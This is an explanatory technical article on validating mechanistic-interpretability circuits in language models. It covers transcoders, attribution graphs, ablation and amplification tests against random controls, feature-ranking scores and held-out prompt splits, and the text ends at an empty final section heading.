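# Testing circuit features in language models by ablation and amplification on held-out prompts

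## Features, candidate circuits and the need for a causal test

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside a neural network that produce its behaviour. For language models, much of this work is circuit discovery. A researcher chooses a behaviour, such as writing "an" rather than "a" before a noun that begins with a vowel, and runs an algorithm that ranks the model's internal parts by how much they seem to contribute to it. The highest-ranked parts and the connections between them form a candidate circuit, which is a hypothesis about what causes the behaviour.

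A candidate circuit needs a test because discovery algorithms rely on approximations, and because a part can look important on the few prompts a researcher studied and do nothing elsewhere. To test the circuit, researchers switch its parts off, or multiply their activity, on prompts that weren't used to choose them. They then compare the change in the model's output with the change they get from doing the same to randomly chosen parts.

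### Features and the networks that compute them

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both read from the residual stream and add their results back to it. At the end, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

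Most individual neurons in a model's MLPs respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret. The likely reason, according to Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) in *circuit-tracer*, is that models have to represent many more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore train a sparse dictionary, an auxiliary network that re-expresses the model's activity in a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. In work on feature circuits, these units are called features, and each has an activation on each token and a direction that it writes into the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses the word more broadly, for any structure in a model's activations that corresponds to a concept.

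The dictionary that matters most for circuits is the transcoder, which imitates one MLP. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give its two steps. From the vector h that enters the MLP, the transcoder computes the feature activations

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

and from these it predicts the MLP's output as

W_dec z + b_dec.

Each row of W_enc is the direction that one feature detects, and the row's dot product with h measures how far h points in that direction. The function f is often a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature writes to the output. Suppose a feature's dot product is 2.5 on some token and its entry in b_enc is −1. Its activation is then 1.5, and if its column in W_dec is (0.2, −0.4), it contributes (0.3, −0.6) to the output. On a token where the dot product is only 0.6, the sum is −0.4, so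 the ReLU returns zero and the feature contributes nothing.

Training adjusts the matrices and the b terms to bring the prediction close to the real MLP output while keeping few features active. The language model itself does not change. Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders with 163,840 features per layer for Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses the same two formulas but reconstructs its own input. It therefore describes what a model represents at one place, whereas a transcoder stands in for a step of computation. When an MLP lies between two SAE features, researchers can only estimate the influence of one on the other, because MLPs are nonlinear. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used such estimates to build circuits from SAE features. Transcoder features bridge the MLP nonlinearity, which makes the links between them much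 easier to compute. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature writes to the output of the MLP in its own layer and in every later layer.

Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active and listing the vocabulary tokens it makes more or less likely. These labels can be wrong. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how a model adds two-digit numbers and at first mislabelled a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" as one for "a sum ending in 5". They could correct the label because addition has a small set of inputs that can all be checked, which is true of few behaviours.

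### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues also introduced the attribution graph, and many candidate circuits now take this form. Each graph describes a single prompt and can be computed with the open-source library circuit-tracer.

The first step is to replace every MLP in the model with its transcoder, which gives a replacement model that roughly copies the original. With their largest dictionary for an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a set of prompts that excluded easy cases. To correct the remaining mismatch on the prompt being studied, they add an error term at each MLP, equal to the MLP's true output minus the transcoder's prediction. The result, called the local replacement model, reproduces the original's output exactly, but only on that prompt, because the error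 terms are constants recorded from it.

Next they also freeze the attention pattern and the normalisation denominator, both sources of nonlinearity, at the values recorded on the prompt. The attention pattern is the weights with which each position draws on earlier positions, and normalisation rescales a vector by its size before it enters a component. After this, only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers lie between the output of one feature and the input of the next. Apart from constant biases, a feature's preactivation (its value before f) is therefore a sum of contributions from the input tokens, earlier features and error terms.

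Those contributions are the edges of the graph. For a source feature s and a target t, the edge is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the amount by which the target's preactivation rises per unit of it. A single backward pass, the gradient computation familiar from training, yields the edges from all earlier nodes into one target. The algorithm repeats this for the most likely output tokens and for the features that matter most to them. Hanna and Ameisen stopped at 7,500 features per prompt, and their largest model took a minute or two.

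Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step is pruning. The algorithm takes the absolute values of the edges and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to one. A node's influence is the product of the rescaled edges along a path to the output, summed over all such paths. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges, the sum A + A² + A³ + … equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I, which can be computed with a single matrix inversion. With the usual settings, the algorithm keeps the top nodes that together hold 80% of the influence, and then the top edges that hold 98% of what remains. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, this removes about nine nodes in ten and leaves roughly one edge in 500. Because the algorithm uses absolute values, a feature that suppresses the output can survive pruning as easily as one that promotes it.

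On the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen-3 14B continues with "an". Hanna and Ameisen's pruned graph contains features for "accountant", which feed features that promote "an". The model appears to select the noun before it writes the article.

### Why the graph is not enough

With attention and normalisation frozen, an edge in this graph is exactly the amount that the source adds to the target on that prompt. Of the older methods, switching off every active feature in turn is slow because it requires one run of the model per feature, and gradient estimates are fast but, as Hanna and colleagues note, of lower quality.

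But researchers studying a circuit usually want to know what would happen if a feature were absent. Removing a feature is a large change, while the graph describes how the sums come out at a single point. Suppose a target feature receives +3 from feature A and −1 from everything else. Its activation is 2, and the edge from A is 3. With A switched off, the preactivation is −1, which f turns into zero, so the target falls by 2, not 3. Deviations like this add up from layer to layer, and features that were inactive on the original prompt may become active.

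Ameisen and colleagues measured the mismatch between the local replacement model and the original by making the same change in both. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over more layers. Across 20 prompts, they also found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of switching the first feature off. This correlation is strong enough to help researchers choose which features to test, but not to replace the test, especially for features many layers before the output.

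Attention is a more serious gap, because the graph treats the attention pattern as fixed. Ameisen and colleagues use a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". The model completes it with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" token. It doesn't show why the model attended to that token, which is the interesting part. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a method that explains attention patterns through pairs of interacting features and adds the result to the graph. Much work, including Hanna and Ameisen's planning study, still treats attention patterns as fixed.

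The graph also omits inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "can't answer" features are active unless features for a known person or fact suppress them, so an ordinary graph of a correct answer would not contain them. Error terms have no inputs, so where they carry much of the influence, the graph can't trace it further back.

Finally, each graph describes one prompt, and features are often narrower than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. A "say during" feature picked from one of those prompts would therefore be inactive on at least one of the others.

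Intervening in the original model avoids several of these problems, because that model computes the effects of the change. The researcher changes the activations from z to z′ and adds W_dec(z′ − z) to the MLP's output. For the feature with activation 1.5 and direction (0.2, −0.4), zero ablation (setting the activation to zero) means adding (−0.3, 0.6). Because the edit adds only this difference, it preserves whatever the transcoder failed to capture. Hanna and Ameisen tested their planning features this way and used random features for comparison.

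Some results of such an edit are uninformative. When attention stays frozen, the effect on the next feature along an edge is almost guaranteed, because it follows from the same fixed weights that produced the edge. Ameisen and colleagues therefore consider the real test to be whether the change carries on through later features and reaches the output.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails when the researcher removes the circuit. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when the researcher keeps only the circuit and overwrites the rest of the model's activity with reference values.

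Suppose a model answers "Paris" whenever an internal score passes a threshold, and a "France" feature and a "capital city" feature each add 2 points to that score. If the threshold is 3, switching off either feature leaves a score of 2 and the answer disappears, so each feature is necessary but not sufficient. If the threshold is 1, either feature produces the answer on its own, so each is sufficient but not necessary. The pair is necessary and sufficient in both cases.

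In the version with the low threshold, switching off "France" would leave the answer unchanged even though the feature supplies half the score, so an unchanged answer after ablation doesn't show that a feature had no effect. Ameisen and colleagues often saw several mechanisms contribute in parallel, so they consider strict necessity too narrow a standard. It also helps to record a continuous quantity, such as a logit or a probability, instead of only whether the answer changed.

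In real models, breaking a behaviour tends to be easier than sustaining it with a small circuit. Marks and colleagues measured both for subject-verb agreement on held-out sentence pairs, scoring only the later two-thirds of each circuit. Removing a few nodes eliminated the models' performance. Preserving most of it with everything else set to average values took about 100 nodes in Pythia-70M, a very small model, and about 500 in the larger Gemma-2-2B. Barez and colleagues say that a typical circuit explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour and that circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once.

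### The procedure in outline

Testing a short list of top features is a more modest exercise than proving a complete circuit. It has five steps.

1. **Split the prompts.** Divide them into a discovery split, for finding and choosing features, and a test split, which stays untouched until the choice is final.
2. **Rank the features.** On the discovery split, compute each feature's attribution, an estimate of how much it contributes to the output, and combine the estimates across prompts.
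3. **Fix the tested set.** Take the top K features, say ten, and write them down before running anything on the test split.
4. **Intervene.** On each test prompt, set the activations of the tested set to zero, or amplify them by a factor such as five, and record how much the output changes.
5. **Compare with a random control.** Repeat the same intervention with ten features drawn at random from comparable places in the model. The causal gap is the absolute difference between the two mean changes. If ablating the tested set lowers the log-probability of the correct token by 1.8 on average, and ablating random features lowers it by 0.2, the causal gap is 1.6.

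## Ranking the features to be tested

A sparse dictionary can hold more than a hundred thousand features per layer, but only about ten can be tested, so much of the outcome depends on the score used to choose them. Some scores rely only on observational evidence, favouring features whose recorded activations are higher when the behaviour occurs. Other scores estimate how the output would respond if a feature changed, which is closer to what an ablation measures.

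### Scores from recorded activations

The simplest score is the correlation, across prompts, between a feature's activation and an output such as the log-probability of the correct token. Another score, the class difference, is the feature's mean activation on prompts where the behaviour occurs minus its mean on prompts where it doesn't. A third, the probe coefficient, is the slope of a linear probe, which is a straight line fitted to predict the output from the activation. The slope also implies how much the output would change if the activation changed by a given amount.

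Suppose a feature has activations of 0, 0, 2 and 4 on four prompts, and the log-probabilities of the correct token are −3, −2.5, −1.5 and −1. If the behaviour occurs only on the last two prompts, the class difference is 3. The correlation is 0.95 and the probe coefficient is 0.45. If the coefficient measured a causal effect, zero-ablating the feature on the fourth prompt would lower the log-probability by 4 × 0.45, or 1.8. We can't conclude that from these numbers, because the feature might respond to something that makes the question easy while the model computes its answer elsewhere.

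### Scores from gradients and graphs

Gradient attribution estimates the effect of the ablation itself. Let a be the feature's activation on a prompt, d the direction it writes, and g the gradient of the output with respect to the model's activations at that place. The predicted change from zero ablation is

−a (d · g),

added up over the token positions where the feature is active. The product d · g is the rate at which the output rises as the feature grows. If it is 0.1 on the fourth prompt, the prediction is −0.4, far from the probe's −1.8. One backward pass gives g for every feature, so the cost depends on the number of prompts and not on the size of the dictionary.

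To rank features, researchers average this quantity over the discovery split, and they should multiply before averaging. For example, if a feature has activation 4 and d · g = 0.5 on half the prompts, and both are zero on the rest, the quantity averages −1. Multiplying the average activation (2) by the average d · g (0.25) and negating the result gives only −0.5, because this does not account for the feature being active on the same prompts where the model is sensitive to it.

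Ranking features by how often they recur across attribution graphs is a cruder way to combine prompts. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this method in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* to study how Qwen-3 models store and retrieve facts for an AI agent. They traced 200 graphs for each memory operation, counted how often each feature ranked in a graph's top 20, and tested the ten most frequent features on held-out prompts.

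Counting keeps one unusual prompt from dominating the list, but it ignores the size of each contribution, so a feature that ranks twentieth in every graph places above one that ranks first in two-thirds of them. Counting can also favour features that respond to the prompt's format, because the format is the same in every prompt. In the smallest Qwen-3 model, the features that Mao and colleagues found for answering from memory were active only on formatting tokens, and ablating them had no detectable effect.

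A list ranked by influence can mix features that promote the answer with features that suppress it. If ablating one feature lowers the answer's log-probability by 1 and ablating another raises it by 1, ablating both may produce no change on average, even though each feature affects the answer. A researcher who plans to report a mean change should keep the sign of each attribution and either choose features with the same sign or test the two groups separately.

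### Why activations don't determine effects

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, proved that observational scores generally can't determine what an intervention will do. Their smallest example has an activation with two coordinates that are equal on every prompt, H = (X, X), and an output that equals the second coordinate, F = x₂. The first coordinate therefore predicts the output perfectly, and a probe on it has a coefficient of 1. If 1 is added to the first coordinate alone, the probe predicts that the output will rise by 1, but the output doesn't change because it depends only on the second coordinate.

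No analysis of the recorded data could have caught the mistake. If the output had been F = x₁, every prompt would have produced the same activations and the same output, but the edit would have changed the output by 1. F = 5x₁ − 4x₂ also fits the data, and with that function the edit would change the output by 5. Collecting more prompts doesn't help as long as the two coordinates move together.

The general result is that if an edit moves activations in a direction in which the prompts never varied, the observational data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign, within a broad class of possible output functions. Guo and colleagues checked how far this applied to their experiment, which compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length. Each group had at most eleven prompts, which can vary in at most ten directions, while the models' activation vectors have between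 768 and 4,096 entries at every token position. In the median case, more than 99.9% of the length of a steering edit lay outside the observed variation. This figure is specific to their design, because a larger sample would cover more directions.

Curvature can also make the probe differ from the true effect. If F(x) = x³ and the prompts supply only x = −1 and x = 1, the line through the two points has slope 1, but F has slope 3 at both. Ablation has a further discrepancy because activation and sensitivity are linked, which makes the order of averaging matter. In the four models that Guo and colleagues studied, this link contributed more to the attribution than average activation did for 17 to 52% of the feature-task pairs.

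The limit established by the proof does not apply to someone who has the model's weights. They know the output function, and its gradient provides the information missing from the recordings.

### How large the difference is in practice

The four models were GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an SAE on the residual stream at one layer. Eleven tasks covered factual recall, antonyms, arithmetic and patterns set up within the prompt. Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts to select features and 1,755 others to evaluate them. They measured the log-probability of the correct answer and expressed it in standard deviations within each task.

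Many of the comparisons start from features chosen by FDFI, an observational method that fits a predictor of the output to all the activations and allows for correlations among them. For these features, the median attribution was 2.8 to 4.6% of the probe coefficient, depending on the model. Noise in the coefficients does not explain the gap, because in simulations where the true coefficient equalled the attribution, the median ratio was between 7 and 23%.

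Guo and colleagues also compared the attribution and the probe coefficient against real interventions. They took the features with the largest coefficients and moved the model's activations slightly along each feature's direction. In all 380 feature-task pairs, the attribution predicted the change in the output more closely than the coefficient did. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times the true effect.

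In single-feature ablations, the gradient prediction had the same sign as the realised change in 91 to 97% of cases with a nonzero change, against 17 to 35% for the probe. This comparison disadvantages the probe because it read only the last token of the prompt. It therefore predicted no change for any feature that was active only earlier, and a prediction of zero counted as a miss. Probes that averaged over all the prompt's tokens almost never had this problem, but they still disagreed with the attribution about the sign in 16 to 54% of cases. Gradient predictions were less reliable about size. Their correlation with the realised changes was above 0.94 in GPT-2 and Llama but only about 0.6 in the two Gemma models.

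A feature ranked first can have less effect when ablated than one ranked much lower. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that FDFI ranked first of 39 for this task raised the probability to 0.353. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. Predictions from the gradient were close to both results. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

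Guo and colleagues ran the comparison closest to a held-out circuit test, using sets of up to ten features. For each of 28 combinations of model and task, they used six rules to choose six sets of the same size, then ablated each set on prompts outside the folds used to compute the attributions. The table shows how much the mean effect of the set chosen by attribution exceeded that of each other set.

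| Rival rule | Advantage of attribution (standard deviations) | Combinations in which attribution did better |
|---|---|---|
| Probe coefficient | 1.06 | 28 of 28 |
| Correlation | 0.95 | 28 of 28 |
| Rank test between high and low outputs | 0.93 | 28 of 28 |
| Class difference | 0.72 | 24 of 28 |
| FDFI | 0.49 | 23 of 28 |

Gemma-2-9B accounts for much of the attribution rule's average advantage. The result against FDFI is uncertain because its interval includes zero when the tasks are resampled. The rule chose the set with the largest predicted total effect on the same quantity that the test measured, so some advantage is unsurprising. However, this match is a reason to use the rule when planning an ablation test on that quantity. Sets chosen by probe coefficient had almost no effect in any model, probably because their features were rarely active on the held-out prompts.

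Guo and colleagues worked with SAE features at one layer and did not test recurrence, so their data do not show whether counting recurrences ranks features as well as averaging signed attributions. Recurrence does avoid the basic problem with correlation, because it starts from attribution graphs, which are built from the model's derivatives.

### Features that match a concept and do nothing

A researcher may also choose a feature because its direction resembles that of a known concept. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this in a toy network that compresses 32 inputs into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Since the true direction for each input was known, Bal could find the SAE feature with the highest cosine similarity to it and ablate that feature.

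In a deliberately degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features (77%) were never active on 500 samples that contained their input, so switching them off changed nothing. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of 22 (9%) were causally inert, even though their directions matched with cosines above 0.999.

The paper's abstract describes the higher figure as the share of features that pass the usual similarity threshold of 0.90, but according to the body of the paper, only one of the 17 inert features passed it. When Bal retrained both SAEs with stricter numerical controls, 3 of the 18 features that passed the threshold in the degraded SAE were inert (17%). In the well-trained SAE, the count was again 2 of 22.

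Good training doesn't remove the problem, because it can come from the geometry of the network. The toy network stored some pairs of inputs in opposite directions along a single axis, and the SAE learned one feature for the axis. Since activations can't be negative, the feature was active for one input and never for the other. Forcing the feature's value could still change the output for the second input, so a feature can be inert under ablation and still useful for steering. Bal also tried a published SAE for GPT-2, where 7 of 83 concepts had a close match and one of the 7 was inert, but 7 is too few to estimate a rate for real models.

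This failure is easy to screen out by checking, before ranking, that each feature is active on a reasonable share of the discovery prompts. Gradient attribution for zero ablation does this automatically, because it multiplies by the activation and so gives inactive features a score of zero. Ranking by direction or by label has no such safeguard.

Clear labels are a weak guide to how well features can steer a model. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability by how well a language model could predict from a written description whether a feature would be active on new text. They scored steering by whether adding a feature's direction brought its concept into the output while the text stayed fluent and followed the instruction. Kendall's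 tau between the two scores was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Tau is the share of SAE pairs that both scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so the two scores agreed on roughly 65% of pairs and disagreed on 35%.

These comparisons were between whole SAEs, so they are only indirect evidence about which features to pick within one. Wang and colleagues also ranked individual features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. Features chosen this way steered 52.5% better on average than those from the best earlier method they compared, and interpretability was no longer associated with steering performance.

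A feature with a clear label and a real effect may still push the output in different directions on different prompts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same features from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and found that few had one consistent effect on the logits. The effects varied especially widely for features involved in copying and rule-following, which would be expected if the token to be copied changes with the prompt. A ranking should therefore measure attribution to each prompt's correct token, because a copying feature's attribution to one fixed token could average out to almost nothing.

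### What activation scores are good for

Activation scores remain useful for proposing candidates. They need only a forward pass, and researchers can store the activations once and reuse them for many behaviours. They also work when gradients are small even for features that matter. When a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, the log-probability rises by only about 0.01 for each unit added to that token's logit, so every feature that contributes to the answer gets a tiny attribution. Gradient predictions can also fail when the planned change is large, as it often is in amplification.

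*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) uses activation scores to narrow the search for features that make a model refuse harmful requests. The researchers started with dictionaries of 16,384 to 131,072 features, compared how often each feature was active on safety-related prompts and on neutral text, and kept the 300 with the strongest contrast. They then fixed each candidate's activation at a set value and discarded those that barely changed the output, which left between 75 and 300 features depending on the model and dictionary. In one Gemma-2-2B setting, 88 of the 100 remaining features could raise the refusal rate by ten percentage points. Because the second step discarded weak features, it is impossible to say how much of that success came from the activation contrast, but the contrast did reduce the number of interventions to a few hundred.

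The choice of comparison prompts affects which features this first pass finds. If a feature's activation is 3 on every prompt of a task, it won't correlate with the output across those prompts, however much the model depends on it. Comparing the task prompts with neutral text would find it, as Khan and colleagues' method could. A practical order is to gather a few hundred candidates using a loose threshold on the activation contrast, add the features with the strongest gradient attribution in case the contrast missed them, and rank the combined list by signed attribution.

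### Choosing K

Researchers should use the discovery split to choose K, the number of features to test. One way is to add up attributions from the top of the list until they reach a chosen share of the total. If features that push in the same direction have attributions of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the total is 2.0 and the first three cover 85% of it, so a target of 80% gives a K of 3. Another way is to ablate growing sets of features on discovery prompts and stop where the effect levels off. This takes more compute, but it captures interactions that a sum of separate attributions misses.

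Many researchers set K to ten. Mao and colleagues did so for their ablations, and Guo and colleagues set ten as a maximum. A fixed number makes results easier to compare between models, but it can understate a mechanism that is spread over many features, as Mao and colleagues found in their larger models. If K is very large, the lower ranks fill up with features that the model uses for all kinds of text, and ablating them can damage the output for reasons unrelated to the behaviour.

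Whatever the method, K has to be fixed before anyone runs the test split. Suppose a researcher tries five values of K on that split, obtains causal gaps of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and reports the 0.9. The researcher has then used the test prompts to choose the feature set, and the reported gap tends to be too high because it is the largest of five noisy estimates. A researcher can still measure how the effect depends on K by listing all five values in advance and naming the one that will decide the result. The same record should include the ranking score, the rule for breaking ties, the token positions where the intervention will apply, and the layer, index and expected sign of every chosen feature.

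## Keeping discovery prompts apart from test prompts

Features reach the top of a ranking partly because of real effects and partly because of luck. A language model computes the same logits each time it reads the same prompt, so the luck comes from which prompts the researcher happened to collect. A feature that matters only on a few unusual prompts will rank high if several of them land in the discovery split. Statisticians call the resulting overestimate of its effect the winner's curse. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) write in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that it is worst when many candidates are nearly tied for the top place.

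### How much luck adds to the top scores

Suppose a researcher ranks 1,000 features whose effects each average zero over all prompts of the kind under study. Each feature's effect varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.20, independently of the other features. With 140 discovery prompts, each feature's mean effect has a standard error of 0.20/√140, or about 0.017.

A feature picked in advance would rarely have a mean more than 0.034 from zero, but the largest of 1,000 such means is typically about 0.055, and the top ten average about 0.045. The naive standard error for an average of ten independent means is 0.017/√10, or 0.0053, so the top ten's average is about eight standard errors from zero. A researcher who forgot about the selection would consider this overwhelming evidence of an effect. On 60 fresh prompts, the same ten features have an expected effect of zero.

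The bias grows slowly with the size of the dictionary. If the researcher searched 163,840 equally noisy features instead of 1,000, the top ten would average about 0.07. Collecting four times as many discovery prompts would halve the bias.

Selection also exaggerates the effects of features that do matter. Suppose the true effects follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.017, the same as the standard error. The top ten features would then average about 0.063 on the discovery prompts and about half that, 0.032, on fresh ones.

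Neuroscientists argued over this problem after *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) criticised "double dipping", using the same data to select measurements and then test them. One demonstration used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records activity in many small volumes of the brain called voxels. The researchers kept the voxels that responded differently to any two conditions in the whole recording, then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier appeared to decode which task a person was doing with more than 90% accuracy, but it did as well when random numbers replaced the fMRI data.

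When they selected the voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real recordings, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the category of picture fell to about 75% and stayed significant. The classifier had always used separate training and test runs, but the earlier voxel selection had used both. A circuit researcher makes the same mistake by ranking features on all the prompts before splitting the prompts into discovery and test sets.

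Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one circular analysis in 57 of 134 fMRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008. They did not conclude that the main claims of those papers were wrong, since some of the distortions may have been small. The problem also occurs outside neuroscience. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reviews from 17 fields that had found leakage, a flaw in how researchers gather or process data that usually makes a model look better than it is. The reviews covered 294 affected papers, and one of the eight types of leakage was selecting features using the training and test data together.

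### What to fix before opening the test split

Choosing K, or anything else, on the test split inflates the result. A researcher who tries three multipliers, two token positions and two output measures there gets twelve results. If the features had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one result would look significant at the 5% level 46% of the time. The tests share prompts, so the true figure is lower, but the reported significance level is still wrong.

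The researcher should therefore settle these choices while the test split is still closed:

| Choice | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Ranking | The final list of features, with any rescaling computed from discovery prompts only |
| K | One number, or several with the deciding one named |
| Multiplier | Zero for ablation, and the exact factor for amplification |
| Token position | The last token, every token where the feature is active, or some other fixed rule |
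| Output measure | Probability, log-probability or logit, for which token, and how to average it |
| Prompt filters | Every reason for leaving out a prompt |

Prompt filters are the easiest of these to overlook. Researchers often keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly. This is reasonable if the filter uses the unmodified model's answers and applies equally to both splits. Dropping test prompts because the ablation had no effect on them would guarantee a good result. Even a filter that doesn't depend on the intervention can mislead if it removes hard cases. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study on predicting autism that excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, and so probably overstated its accuracy.

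Some features are too rare to test. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) trained SAEs on two small Pythia models and looked for features tied to particular tokens. The top tokens of the first twelve features selected occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text, too few for an intervention. The researchers then required each candidate token to occur at least 60 times in the data used for scoring. They also excluded features that turned out to be too rare in the final split, under a rule already in their specification. Without a rule set in advance, a researcher could drop features that failed the test and claim they were too rare.

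### Prompts that share a source

A split can also fail because discovery and test prompts come from the same source. Datasets often contain several questions about one document, several prompts built from one question, or hundreds of prompts that fill the same template. If a travel article supplies prompts to both sets, a feature for beaches may rank high on the discovery prompts and have a similar effect on the test prompts, even though it plays no part in the behaviour on prompts from other sources.

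Suppose the 200 prompts in the earlier example come from 20 documents, ten from each, and half the variance in a feature's effect comes from differences between documents. If seven prompts from each document go into the discovery split and three into the test split, the top ten features have an average effect of about 0.09 on the discovery prompts and about 0.08 on the test prompts. Their true effect across all documents of this kind is still zero. The test average is too high because both splits draw on the same 20 documents, so chance differences among those documents affect both. If 14 documents go into the discovery split and the other six into the test split, the expected test effect returns to zero.

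Whether such a result is an error depends on the claim. Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues discuss the same question for brain scans in *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*. Two recordings of one person share that person's peculiarities, so a claim about people in general needs different people in the two halves of the data, while separate recordings are enough for a claim about one person's brain. Similarly, held-out prompts from one template can support a claim about that template, but showing that the result transfers to other kinds of prompt requires a separate test.

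Leakage of this kind often inflates results. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) attributes part of the inflation in earlier work on the same model to rows from the same source item being split between the training and test data. It splits the data by question instead, and its code checks that no question appears in both sets.

Leakage can also push a score down. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) trained a probe to detect when a document contradicts what a model has learned. The dataset stored each example twice, once with a contradiction and once without. A random split could put one version in the training set and the other in the test set, so the probe was tested on a near copy of a training example with the opposite label. With this split, the probe's accuracy at one layer was 0.244, far below chance. Keeping the two versions in the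 same set raised it to 0.56.

Looking inside a model may not reveal the leak. *When Cell Crops Share a Parent* (2026) traced inflated accuracy on a set of cervical-cell images to cells cropped from the same photograph. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that influence a prediction, matched between models that benefited from the leak and models trained without it.

To split by group, the researcher first gives every prompt an identifier for its source. If one question produced five prompts, all five get the same identifier and go to the same side of the split. Near-duplicates and paraphrases count as one source. Questions that draw on the same document also belong together.

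A convenient way to assign the groups is to hash each identifier, which turns the text into a fixed, arbitrary-looking number, and put the groups whose number ends in 0, 1 or 2 in the test split. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends this over a random shuffle with a fixed seed, because adding data changes the shuffle and can move old items between splits without anyone noticing. With only a few groups, a hash may produce uneven splits, so it is safer to assign the groups once and save the list.

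The researcher should also report what share of test prompts have a sibling in the discovery split. This share is not always zero in circuit work. For example, Mao and colleagues split the 200 graphs for each memory operation 70/30 without grouping them by question, although one question could yield several prompts.

Grouping is harder when prompts share sources in two ways. Suppose a dataset combines 12 templates with 20 documents, for a total of 240 prompts. To keep both templates and documents separate, a researcher could use eight templates and 14 documents for discovery (112 prompts) and the remaining four templates and six documents for the test (24 prompts). The other 104 prompts mix a discovery template with a test document or the reverse, so they belong in neither split, but they can serve as extra test conditions. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026), an intervention study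 of three language models, combined familiar and unfamiliar templates, positions and vocabulary in eight conditions. This design can show which kind of change weakens an effect.

### How many prompts to hold out

A larger discovery split makes the right features more likely to reach the list, and a larger test split makes the estimates of their effects more precise. The table applies the earlier example to 200 independent prompts, assuming that one of the 1,000 features has a true effect of 0.05 and the rest have none.

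| Discovery/test prompts | Chance that the feature reaches the top ten | 95% margin for its effect on the test split |
|---|---|---|
| 100/100 | 56% | ±0.039 |
| 140/60 | 73% | ±0.051 |
| 160/40 | 79% | ±0.062 |
| 180/20 | 84% | ±0.088 |

Moving from 140 to 180 discovery prompts raises the chance of finding the feature by 11 percentage points but makes the margin 73% wider. A 70/30 split is a reasonable compromise here, but not necessarily the best choice in general. The number of prompts in each set matters more than the ratio. Guo and colleagues held out only about 20% of their prompts, but that was still 1,755. The number of groups also matters if the prompts are grouped, because 60 prompts from six documents carry less information than 60 from separate documents.

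When prompts are scarce, the researcher can repeat the split. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the groups into five parts, ranks the features on four, intervenes on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. The researcher must redo the ranking from scratch each time. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, suggests checking the whole procedure by running it with randomly shuffled labels. If it still performs better than chance, information is leaking.

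When the split is repeated, each fold may select different features, so the average measures how well the selection method works rather than how strongly one particular circuit affects the output, as a single split would. A researcher making a claim about particular features can report how many folds selected each one, but testing the final list still requires prompts that didn't influence it. With five folds, any two discovery sets also share three-quarters of their prompts, so treating the five results as independent experiments would overstate the certainty.

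### When the test chooses the circuit

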